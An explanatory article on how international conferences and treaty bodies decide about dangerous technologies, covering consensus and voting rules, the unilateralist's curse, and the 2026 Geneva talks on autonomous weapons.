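# How International Conferences Decide About Technologies That Could Threaten Humanity's Survival

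## International conferences and dangerous technologies

International conferences are formal meetings where governments negotiate rules, supervise existing ones, or state a common position. Since the mid-twentieth century, governments have used them to make joint decisions about weapons and other technologies that one country could develop but whose effects would cross borders. Some conferences end in a treaty, a written agreement between states under international law. Many more end in a resolution, guideline or declaration, and some end without an agreed text.

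An existential-risk technology is one whose misuse, accident or loss of control could kill most people or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Six technologies are the main cases. Nuclear weapons release the energy of atomic nuclei, and smoke from a large nuclear war could darken the sky and cause a famine that killed more people than the explosions. Biological weapons are germs or toxins spread on purpose, and an engineered germ could keep spreading long after the attack. Geoengineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, such as putting sulphate particles into the upper air to reflect sunlight. Mirror life would be organisms built from mirror images of life's ordinary molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision, and states held another round of talks about them in 2026. Advanced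 AI means systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work and that their makers might fail to control. Autonomous weapons fit the definition least well, since few people expect them to threaten humanity's survival on their own. But diplomats have spent more than a decade on them, and those talks offer lessons.

### Why one state's choice concerns the others

The most obvious reason to discuss dangerous technologies at international conferences is that their harm crosses borders. A country that sprays sulphates to cool its own summers also cools everyone else's, and carriers of an escaped germ take it to other countries.

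There is also a statistical reason, which holds even if every government means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered situations in which any of several actors can take a step that affects them all. If each acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

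Suppose that releasing some technology would do more harm than good. In the model, each of *N* actors forms an estimate of the technology's value, equal to the true value plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate comes out positive. Let *p* be the chance that a given actor gets a positive estimate by mistake. That actor holds back with probability 1 − *p*, all *N* actors hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

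*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten actors each have a 5% chance of error, the chance that none of them errs is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so *P*, the chance of a release, is about 40%. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, twenty nations can release sulphate aerosols. At the same error rate, *P* rises to 64%.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the actors' errors are independent, but real governments read the same scientific papers and watch one another. If all ten relied on a single flawed assessment, they would err together, and the chance of a release would be 5%. Partly shared errors would usually put the chance between 5% and 40%. The 40% figure therefore illustrates how risk grows with the number of actors and is not a forecast. The model also assumes that every actor wants the common good. A government that expects to keep the benefits while others bear the risk may go ahead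 even if it assesses that risk correctly.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as one historical case. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it, judging that ending nuclear secrecy was worth the help it might give to countries seeking the weapon. Bostrom and colleagues say it may still be too early to tell whether that judgment was wrong. They are more critical of Thomas Austin, a livestock farmer who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for sport in 1859.

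How much the curse matters depends on how naive the actors are. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects to treating it as a collective action problem that affects all agents. An actor who understands the situation can infer that if it is the only one in favour, its own estimate is probably too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the correction for one simple case, in which true values and errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If two actors could each go ahead, each should do so only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. This is sound advice, but following it requires each actor to know roughly how many others there are and how they reason, and a cabinet seems unlikely to do the calculation.

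*The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), made the more practical proposal of deferring to existing laws and customs that take the decision away from individuals. Almost any rule that names one decider would remove the group's bias towards action. Even letting the tallest person decide would work, though the group would be stuck with that person's mistakes and the rule would have little hope of wide acceptance. An international conference is an attempt to replace states' separate judgements with one joint judgement, under a rule they might accept.

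Joint judgement brings the opposite danger. Where a treaty needs every signatory's ratification, a single mistaken refusal stops it, and the chance of such a refusal rises with the number of states. Ten states, each with a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a good treaty, would lose it 40% of the time. If all 193 members of the United Nations had to agree, failure would be nearly certain. Much of conference procedure exists to manage both dangers, and a rule that reduces one often increases the other.

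### Kinds of meeting

Five kinds of meeting matter. In the table, a *party* is a state that has formally accepted a treaty and is bound by it.

| Meeting | Who attends | How often | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic conference | States that want a say in a new treaty, whether or not they later join | Once per treaty, sometimes over several sessions | The text of a treaty |
| Conference of the parties (COP) | All parties to an existing treaty, with others as observers | Usually every year or every second year | Decisions, guidelines, amendments, protocols |
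| Review conference | All parties to an existing treaty | Every few years, commonly five | An assessment of the treaty and agreed readings of its terms |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Every year, mainly September to December | Resolutions |
| Political summit | Leaders and ministers whom a host invites, sometimes with companies | Whenever a host offers | Declarations and voluntary pledges |

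The modern law of treaties itself came from a diplomatic conference. The General Assembly convened it, and delegates met in Vienna in the spring of 1968 and 1969. They adopted the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) on 22 May 1969, and the conference then dissolved.

A COP, by contrast, lasts as long as its treaty. *Status and Functions of the Conferences or Meetings of Parties* (2025), a resolution by the Institute of International Law, a learned society of international lawyers, defines a COP for environmental treaties as an intergovernmental body that is established by the treaty and made up of all its parties. COPs began in environmental law in the early 1970s. In *Conferences of the Parties beyond international environmental law*, Rioseco (2023) counted at least ten that treaties in other fields have set up since 2000, including those of the Arms Trade Treaty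 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. A "meeting of the states parties" is usually the same kind of body.

Lawyers have argued about what kind of legal body a COP is. The best-known answer comes from Churchill and Ulfstein (2000), in *Autonomous Institutional Arrangements in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. Environmental treaties had come to follow a pattern of setting up a COP with decision-making powers, a secretariat and one or more specialist committees. Churchill and Ulfstein found this arrangement too ad hoc to be an international organisation in the traditional sense, but more than a diplomatic conference, because a treaty had created it and it continued between sessions. They called such bodies "autonomous institutional arrangements". The bodies are autonomous partly because they are separate from the member states and from any existing organisation, and partly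 because they have their own ways of making law and checking compliance.

Others see a COP as only a series of diplomatic conferences held on a schedule. Fitzmaurice (2023), in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*, thinks a COP can be either, depending on what it is discussing and whether states must take further action before its decisions bind them. That seems right, so one has to read the treaty, rather than rely on the label, to learn what a COP can do.

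*Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* (Meyer 2014) describes a practical consequence of this permanence. In a one-off negotiation, willing states can drop a difficult one and continue without it. A conference of the parties (COP) generally cannot exclude a member from its votes, so a state may shape rules that it never means to accept. Meyer's example is the 2010 meeting in Kampala of the members of the International Criminal Court. The court's statute already listed the crime of aggression, and the meeting adopted amendments that defined it and set the conditions under which the court could try it. In practice, adoption required consensus, meaning that no state formally objected and no vote was held. States that wanted weaker amendments got them, and some of those states probably never intended to ratify. In Meyer's view, permanent membership also makes governments readier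 to compromise, because each knows it will have a seat at the next negotiation.

Review conferences are common in arms control. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, and its parties have used review conferences to adopt by consensus a long series of what they call understandings and additional agreements about what the treaty's articles mean. Some treaties, such as the Convention on Cluster Munitions, have both a regular meeting of the parties and a separate review conference.

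The UN General Assembly has the widest membership but little legal power. According to the United Nations' *About the General Assembly*, it decides important questions, such as those on peace and security, by a two-thirds majority and other questions by a simple majority. Its resolutions are recommendations that states have no legal duty to follow, though the children's rights organisation CRIN notes an exception for the UN budget. In this field, the Assembly is mainly useful for starting other processes, such as the Vienna conference. Summits are not based on a treaty and usually have no fixed rules of procedure, so a host can arrange one within months and choose who attends. The resulting declaration has as much weight as its signatories later give it.

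### What a meeting can produce

A binding decision creates a legal obligation for states. A new treaty binds the states that accept it, as does a protocol, which is a treaty attached to an earlier one. An amendment changes an existing treaty, normally only for the parties that accept the change. Some treaties also let the COP bind parties by its own decision. For example, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, can "adjust" the timetable for phasing out a listed chemical. Churchill and Ulfstein record such adjustments in 1990 and 1992. They also note that some writers call a power *legislative* if a majority can bind a minority that cannot opt out, and *quasi-legislative* if the minority can opt out by objecting.

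Most decisions that COPs adopt are not fully binding. A semi-binding decision has no legal force of its own but still influences how states act or how a treaty is interpreted. Lawyers more often use the broader, vaguer term "soft law". In the 1980s, for example, a group of mostly European states promised in a protocol to cut their sulphur emissions by 30% by 1993. The protocol did not specify whether a state that met the target could let its emissions rise again. No state ratified anything new, but the treaty's governing body adopted a "common understanding" that emissions had to stay at the lower level. According to Fitzmaurice, such interpretations seriously affected which states counted as in breach.

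The International Court of Justice explained the legal effect of COP decisions in its advisory opinion on climate change, which the United Nations circulated in 2025. These decisions can create obligations where the treaty says so. They can also count as an agreement among the parties about what the treaty means, to the extent that they express agreement in substance, and anyone interpreting the treaty must then take them into account. The opinion itself is not binding, though few governments would want to argue against it in court.

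Guidelines, recommendations and declarations rank lower and create no duty, but they can still change a treaty substantially over time. The Ramsar Convention of 1971 began as an agreement to protect wetlands on a list. Meyer observes that its COP shifted the emphasis to the "wise use" of every wetland in a party's territory through a series of non-binding decisions. Moratoria, such as the one on geoengineering under the biodiversity treaty, fall roughly into this category.

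### From mandate to obligation

A treaty usually starts with a mandate, an agreed instruction on what negotiators may discuss or produce. The mandate for the Paris Agreement on climate change was a 2011 COP decision in Durban. It called for "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". This wording was loose enough for governments that disagreed about the goal to begin negotiations, which lasted four years.

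*Adoption* fixes the treaty text that states can then accept, but does not bind them to its substance. Under the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts a text by a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, unless the same majority decides to apply a different rule. Many conferences choose consensus, as the climate COP did for the Paris text in December 2015.

States then sign the treaty, which usually expresses an intent to join. A signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. *Ratification* is the act by which a state consents to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. Acceptance, approval and accession have the same legal effect, and states that join late usually do so by accession.

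A treaty *enters into force* when it begins to bind the states that have consented to it. The treaty normally sets the condition for this, and if it doesn't, every negotiating state must consent first. The Paris Agreement needed 55 parties accounting for 55% of global emissions and entered into force less than eleven months after its adoption. The Vienna Convention needed 35 states and entered into force in January 1980, more than ten years after its adoption. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith, while states that have not joined have no obligations under it. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a party that does not accept a later amendment remains bound by the old text.

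After a treaty enters into force, its conference of the parties (COP) or review conference checks how the parties are carrying it out and decides what to add. Ordinary decisions go from a proposal on the agenda to adoption at the meeting, and need no ratification afterwards. A summit declaration has no later legal stage, and any follow-up depends on the governments that signed it.

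## Deciding by consensus

Most conferences in this field decide by consensus. The chair proposes a text, and the meeting adopts it without a vote unless a state formally objects or calls for one. This requires less than unanimity. The UNFCCC's *Guide for Presiding Officers* (2017), the UN climate secretariat's handbook for people who chair its talks, quotes a 2002 memorandum in which the UN's Legal Counsel explained the practice. A state can dislike parts of a decision and still let it pass, while putting on record that it dissociates itself from a paragraph or interprets it in its own way.

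The handbook identifies only two international agreements that define consensus. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines it as "the absence of any formal objection". The World Trade Organization's dispute rules add that the objector must be present at the meeting, so a government that stays away cannot block a decision. Under either definition, silence counts as agreement, so a reluctant government has to decide whether it is willing to be seen blocking a decision.

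### From the agenda to the gavel

A conference must adopt an agenda before it can formally discuss anything. In the climate talks, the secretariat and the president draft the agenda, and they must include any item that a party proposes in time. If another party rejects an item at the opening session, the chair normally holds it "in abeyance". The parties adopt the rest of the agenda and start work while the chair looks for a compromise. This helps when the dispute is over one item, but a state that withholds consent from the whole agenda prevents any formal discussion.

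The mandate for the talks also requires consensus. Governments argue over its wording because delegates told to "negotiate a protocol" are writing a treaty, while delegates told to "consider measures" may produce only a list of ideas.

Negotiators then work from a draft full of square brackets. A delegation that objects to a word asks for brackets around it, often with an alternative alongside, and the brackets stay until everyone accepts one version. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which is open to all parties to its treaty, worked this way. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the chair revised from session to session, begins by describing what such a weapon is. The opening words, which would limit the description to that treaty, are in brackets because delegations had not agreed on whether to include that limit.

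The same draft warns that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. A delegation can therefore accept one paragraph provisionally and reopen it if it dislikes the outcome on another. This lets delegations trade concessions, but it also lets one unhappy delegation undo months of work at the end.

More than a hundred delegations cannot easily write a sentence together in public, so the hardest bargaining usually happens in private. If it stalls, the chair may write a compromise without the brackets that mark disputed wording. The chair then no longer waits for every delegation to give up its brackets, and a delegation that is still unhappy has to speak up. In the final open session, the chair looks around the room, declares "I hear no objections, it is so decided" and bangs a gavel. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, describes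 this as the custom of the climate talks, where it has caused a good deal of trouble.

### Blocking the agenda in Geneva

In November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), one state used almost all of these steps to resist a treaty on autonomous weapons. The CCW is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols cover particular weapons and their remains, including landmines, blinding lasers and unexploded munitions. Many governments wanted to add a sixth on autonomous weapons.

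CCW parties decide everything by consensus, including procedure. Many other forums let a majority settle a procedural dispute, but the CCW does not, as Magnus Løvold points out in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty. He quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who thinks consensus in the CCW has turned from an aspiration into a requirement "without which action is impossible".

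Russia had been exploiting this for years. At a 2022 meeting, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, it blocked basic procedural decisions for two days, until the Brazilian chair moved the talks to an informal format. Recording and live streaming then stopped. Russia objected to observers again in 2023, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* records that the parties met informally throughout and negotiated the outcome in private. The 2024 meeting was also informal, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. In 2025 the parties agreed on a shortened format, skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

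The 2026 dispute was about the European Union, which has been an observer since 1995 and has used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. On 12 and 13 November, two annual CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. A Russian delegate complained that the EU had "continued to abuse its status as an observer" to politicise the discussion. Russia would agree to proceed only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any party reported a breach, the whole slot would end. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States also objected to the conditions, though it sided with Russia on the weapons themselves.

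Three days later Russia blocked the agenda of the review conference at its opening session, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Debate on the weapons began that week, but the conference had only five days, and the time spent on observers left less for the mandate. Such a delay does little harm to a state that is content with no result.

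### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference had to decide what the expert group would do next. The group's earlier mandates had been cautious. In 2021, the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023, they instead told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", although support for negotiations had reached a record high.

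That support had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Halfway through the review conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted more in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though this included states merely open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year. A proposal with wider support set the deadline at 2028. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules.

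Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the last two days:

| Time | What the draft mandate provided for |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | The same, but in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
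| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiating a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiating, by consensus, "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
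| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborating an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. By two in the morning the draft no longer committed anyone to a treaty but still contained the verb "negotiate". Russia reportedly objected to that verb and to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing "negotiations" of any kind.

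Other accounts support the beginning and end of this sequence. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), describes a Friday draft under which states would "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", which matches Løvold's version of the afternoon text. Reuters also saw Russian and American delegates huddled around the Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, as the deadline approached. The talks ended just before 5am, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the official draft final document gives the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and that states will decide later whether it should be binding. Løvold, who had a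 side in the dispute, is the main source for the steps in between and for who objected to which word.

Russia's foreign ministry considered further limits and bans on autonomous weapons premature, according to RT's *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster on the conference's opening day. A month earlier the ministry had declined to support the efforts of "radically minded states", according to Kommersant's *Россия не поддержала запрет на оружие с ИИ* (2026). Russia also argued that existing humanitarian law, the rules on how wars may be fought, already governs these weapons. In Geneva it cited a 2024 working paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests.

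The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions, according to Jurist. It had explained why in a 2018 CCW working paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, which argued that automation can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. At a 2021 CCW meeting, an American delegate, Josh Dorosin, proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty.

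Most governments replied that the laws of war were not written with machines that choose targets in mind. The disagreement was real, but under the consensus rule Russia and the United States could block a decision by continuing to object, even if they persuaded no one.

Opinions of the result differed sharply. The Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, hailed a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be viewed less favourably. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Løvold thinks the two powers got the process they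 wanted, in which either can veto any later move towards binding rules.

The older mandates help in judging between these views. The verb "elaborate" was already there in 2021, so it represents no progress, but its object has changed from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument" and now to "an instrument". After five years, the experts may draft a whole document where they could once only discuss measures, but nobody has promised that it will be law, which was a defeat for the states that wanted a protocol.

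### The climate convention's missing voting rule

Unlike the CCW, which was meant to work by consensus, the UN climate convention ended up doing so through accident and obstruction, as Depledge recounts. The convention required its first COP, in Berlin in 1995, to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. The secretariat copied most of the draft rules from earlier treaties. Draft rule 42 was an ordinary clause under which states would seek consensus and, if every effort failed, could decide by a two-thirds vote.

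Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters opposed the fallback vote because they expected a stronger treaty to follow and wanted to be able to block it. American lobbyists linked to the fossil fuel industry advised them, and passed notes to delegations during sessions until the chair banned anyone without a government badge from the floor. The United States and some European countries also insisted on consensus for decisions about money, where developing countries would have outvoted them.

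The parties never agreed on draft rule 42, which covers voting. They apply the other draft rules at every COP as if they had adopted them, so consensus is the default for most decisions. The convention allows amendments by a three-quarters vote, and in 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed using such an amendment to add a voting rule. This would not have required consensus, but governments would have had to ratify the amendment individually. The proposal never gathered enough support and has been on hold since 2018.

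Delegates at COPs have grown so wary of voting that they have disguised it. In 1995, they chose Bonn to host the secretariat after three rounds of what the chair called an "informal confidential survey", which was effectively a secret ballot.

### When the chair gavels anyway

When a conference has no voting rule and no exact definition of consensus, much depends on whether the chair lets an objection block a decision. At the Copenhagen COP in 2009, six countries openly opposed the Copenhagen Accord, a deal that a small group of leaders had drafted, and the conference could not adopt it. A year later in Cancún, only Bolivia objected to a package that contained much of the same substance, because it thought the emission pledges were far too weak. The Mexican president of the COP, Patricia Espinosa, declared the Cancún Agreements adopted, saying that consensus did not mean unanimity and that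 "one delegation does not have the right to veto".

Later presidents went further. In Doha in 2012, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah gavelled through an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emission cuts, while Russia, supported by Belarus and Ukraine, was visibly asking to speak. In Paris in 2015, Laurent Fabius declared the Paris Agreement adopted without acknowledging Nicaragua's request to speak.

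At a meeting of the biodiversity treaty's members in Montreal in December 2022, a delegate of the Democratic Republic of Congo said that his country could not support the Kunming–Montreal framework, a global plan to halt the loss of nature, because it wanted a new fund to pay for the work. Minutes later the Chinese president of the meeting, Huang Runqiu, declared the framework adopted. Other African delegates protested, but a lawyer for the secretariat advised that Congo had not made a formal objection. On that reading, a state can say that it does not support a text and still fail to block it.

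The climate handbook helps explain why a lone objector has little recourse. A party may raise a point of order and appeal the chair's ruling, but under the draft rules the ruling stands unless a majority of those present and voting overturns it. Bolivia had no such majority because nearly everyone else in the room wanted the Cancún text. The same rule would restrain a chair who tried to override half the meeting.

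Both the number of objectors and their power affect whether a chair will overrule them. In 2018 Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming, and no chair overruled them. Overruling a large country can also disrupt later negotiations. After it was overruled in Doha, Russia demanded a review of how the climate talks take decisions, and in June 2013 a dispute over putting that review on the agenda blocked the work of one of the convention's two permanent subsidiary bodies for an entire session. In Geneva in 2026, overruling Russia and the United States would have produced a mandate to negotiate with two military powers that had just denied its validity.

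### The arithmetic of the veto

The formula for the unilateralist's curse also describes a veto, with blocking in place of going ahead. If each of *n* parties independently blocks a text with probability *q*, the text fails with probability

*F* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each of the CCW's 128 parties independently has a 1% chance of blocking a text, the probability that nobody blocks it is 0.99^128, or about 0.28, so the text fails about 72% of the time. For the text to have an even chance of passing, each party's probability of blocking it would have to fall to about 0.5%.

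Assuming that the parties decide independently is as unrealistic here as it was for the curse. The EU's 27 members coordinate their positions, and a government that dislikes a text can stay quiet while a bolder one objects. If all 128 parties always made the same choice, the text would fail only 1% of the time.

Parties also differ in how likely they are to block. Suppose one determined state blocks with 90% probability and the other 127 never do. The text then fails 90% of the time, although the average chance of blocking is only 0.7% per party. If each of the 128 parties independently had that average chance, the text would fail about 59% of the time. Geneva looked more like the first case. By Friday night, agreement on the word "negotiate" depended on one or two capitals and hardly at all on the mood of the other delegations.

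The formula also assumes a fixed text, but negotiators keep changing it. If they weaken a draft until each party's chance of blocking falls from 1% to 0.1%, the risk of failure drops from 72% to 12%. A chair therefore has a strong reason to cut whatever the most reluctant party dislikes. Formal models of voting rules describe such bargaining better, but this simple formula is enough to explain why consensus meetings often end with a weak text rather than none.

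### What consensus buys

Defenders of consensus say it keeps powerful states in the negotiations. Rules on autonomous weapons matter most for the countries that build them, and a protocol without the United States, Russia and Israel would mainly bind other countries. A government that has bargained over every line, and could have blocked anything it was unable to accept, should also find the result easier to carry out. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, had helped propose the one-year deadline, but on the last day he pleaded for compromise: "We cannot leave the table with empty hands."

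The record partly supports this defence. Depledge notes that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement both passed without a voting rule. The claim about compliance is harder to sustain. The United States joined the consensus on Kyoto but never ratified it, Canada ratified it and later withdrew, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. A government gives up little by letting a text pass, and its consent is a poor guide to what the next government will do.

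Critics say consensus limits a text to what the most reluctant government will accept. At the 2022 climate COP, Bangladesh's delegate complained of "lowest common denominator" outcomes that were too weak for the problem they were meant to solve. In the last minutes of the 2021 conference in Glasgow, objections mainly from China, India and South Africa had changed a "phaseout" of coal to a "phase down". Sometimes governments fail to agree on any text, as at the nuclear non-proliferation review conferences of 2015 and 2022. Depledge concludes that consensus has probably made climate action slower and more incremental, though nobody can observe what the same governments would have done under a voting rule, and some might not have taken part.

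The defence seems strongest for the final text of a treaty, when the states that have the technology must decide whether they can live with the rules. It is much weaker for a mandate to start negotiating, which limits no one's weapons and leaves each state free to refuse to ratify the resulting treaty. Russia and the United States would have kept that freedom under the protocol that most of the conference wanted to negotiate. They may still have had reason to object, since a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even for countries outside it. But by blocking the mandate, they prevented the other parties from finding out through negotiation which limits the two might have accepted. Some supporters of a treaty, including the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, now want to negotiate it outside the CCW.

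## Deciding by vote

If the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, the governments that wanted to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons might well have won such a vote in November 2026. But states that lose a vote can still choose whether to comply with the decision, and their choice matters most when they are the states that have the technology.

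### Majorities, supermajorities and weights

Under a simple majority, a proposal passes with more than half of the votes. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so in a body of all 193 UN members the other 184 could outvote them. A supermajority rule requires a larger share, usually two thirds or three quarters, which lets a large enough minority block a proposal. If all 193 members vote, 65 can block a two-thirds decision, so the nine nuclear powers would need 56 allies to block one.

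The result also depends on which states are counted. Many treaties require two thirds of the states "present and voting", which excludes absentees and usually abstainers. If 60 states vote yes, 30 vote no and the other 103 abstain or stay away, the proposal passes with the support of 31% of the membership. If the treaty instead requires a share of all parties, staying away has the same effect as voting no.

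Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, in proportion to money, population or some other measure. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, an informal survey, commodity organisations began using weighted voting after the First World War, and the founders of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank chose it at the end of the Second. The United States holds about a sixth of the IMF's votes, and the Fund's most important decisions need 85%, so the United States can veto them. Such weights can persuade a minority of capable states to join a body they would otherwise avoid, but they leave everyone else with less protection. If states voted on nuclear weapons in proportion to their warheads, Russia and the United States, which own more than four fifths of them, could outvote all other states combined.

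International bodies rarely use votes to bind states that opposed a decision. Meyer lists the well-known exceptions: the UN Security Council, when it acts on threats to peace, and adjustments to the ozone rules, which need majorities among both developed and developing countries. COPs can sometimes adopt non-binding decisions by vote even where a binding one would need consensus. Meyer sees both voting and soft law as ways to avoid deadlock, since few governments would accept a permanent negotiating body that a single state could block.

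### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to decide how large a majority a vote should require. In its sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine one member of a group choosing a voting rule for a class of future decisions. The member weighs two costs.

Buchanan and Tullock call the first the external cost, meaning the harm the member expects from decisions others make against its interests. This cost is highest if any single member can act in the group's name, which resembles the situation behind the unilateralist's curse. It falls as the rule requires more members to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity, because the member can then block anything that would hurt it.

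The second is the cost of reaching a decision, including the value of good bargains that the group never strikes. This cost rises slowly at first as the required majority grows, because the others can replace a member that asks too much. It rises steeply near unanimity, because every member's consent is then indispensable and each can gain by holding out, trying to claim the whole benefit of the agreement for itself.

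Let *K* be the number of votes a decision needs, *C*(*K*) the external cost and *D*(*K*) the cost of deciding. The member prefers the *K* that makes

*C*(*K*) + *D*(*K*)

as small as possible. Suppose that raising the bar from 60 votes to 75 would save a state 30 units of expected harm and add 10 units of bargaining cost. The state should want the higher bar. If going on from 75 to 95 would save 15 units and add 40, it should stop at 75.

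The best voting rule therefore depends on what is at stake for each voter. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to insist on near unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and mention zoning boards that may need nearly all the neighbours to agree before changing how an owner can use a plot. A state that already has a dangerous technology is in a similar position when others propose a ban, because it can expect to lose a lot from their decisions unless almost everyone must agree. A state without the technology gives up little under a ban and may suffer from delay, so it should prefer a rule that requires fewer votes.

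The best voting rule under this calculation may differ from state to state. A state can also compare the best available rule with having no collective decision, and it should stay out if it would do better alone.

### How large a majority to allow more of something

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, asked how large a majority should be required before states increase the use of a technology that any one of them could deploy. His example was spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which might cost about eight billion dollars a year, an amount a medium-sized economy could afford alone. Without a rule, the country that wants the most spraying sets the level for everyone. Weitzman called that country the free driver, by analogy with the free rider, who leaves others to pay for a shared benefit.

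In the model, each person has a preferred level of spraying and loses something for every unit above or below it. Suppose that one unit too much costs a person 3 and one unit too little costs 1. Now consider a small increase from the present level, and let *s* be the share of people who want more. Each of them gains 1 per unit, while everyone else loses 3. The increase does more good than harm if

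*s* × 1 > (1 − *s*) × 3

which simplifies to *s* > 3/4. An increase should therefore have 75% support. A decrease reverses the gains and losses. Those who want less gain 3 and the rest lose 1, so a quarter of the votes should be enough to reduce the spraying. More generally, if a unit too much costs *a* and a unit too little costs *b*, an increase needs a share of *a*/(*a* + *b*). When the two errors cost the same, this gives the ordinary simple majority.

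Suppose five countries of equal population want 0, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units of spraying. The table shows their total losses under different rules, with one vote per country.

| Rule | Resulting level | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| An increase needs 75%, a decrease 25% | 2 | 17 |
| Simple majority | 3 | 20 |
| No rule, so the keenest country decides | 10 | 93 |

Four of the five countries (80%) would vote to raise spraying from zero to 2. Only three would vote to raise it again to 3, so it stays at 2. No other level has a lower total loss.

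Weitzman proposed a permanent assembly with votes in proportion to population, an executive to penalise violators and a court to settle disputes. India and China have about 35% of the world's people, so together they could block any increase or force a cut. He chose the three-to-one ratio "somewhat arbitrarily" and suggested four fifths for more cautious people and two thirds for bolder ones.

The proof relies on everyone having the same three-to-one ratio and on losses rising in a straight line, and Weitzman acknowledged that these assumptions are restrictive. He also had no good explanation for why a country would join and give up its freedom to spray. But he thought agreement might be a little easier to reach here than on emission cuts, because countries would not first have to argue about who pays.

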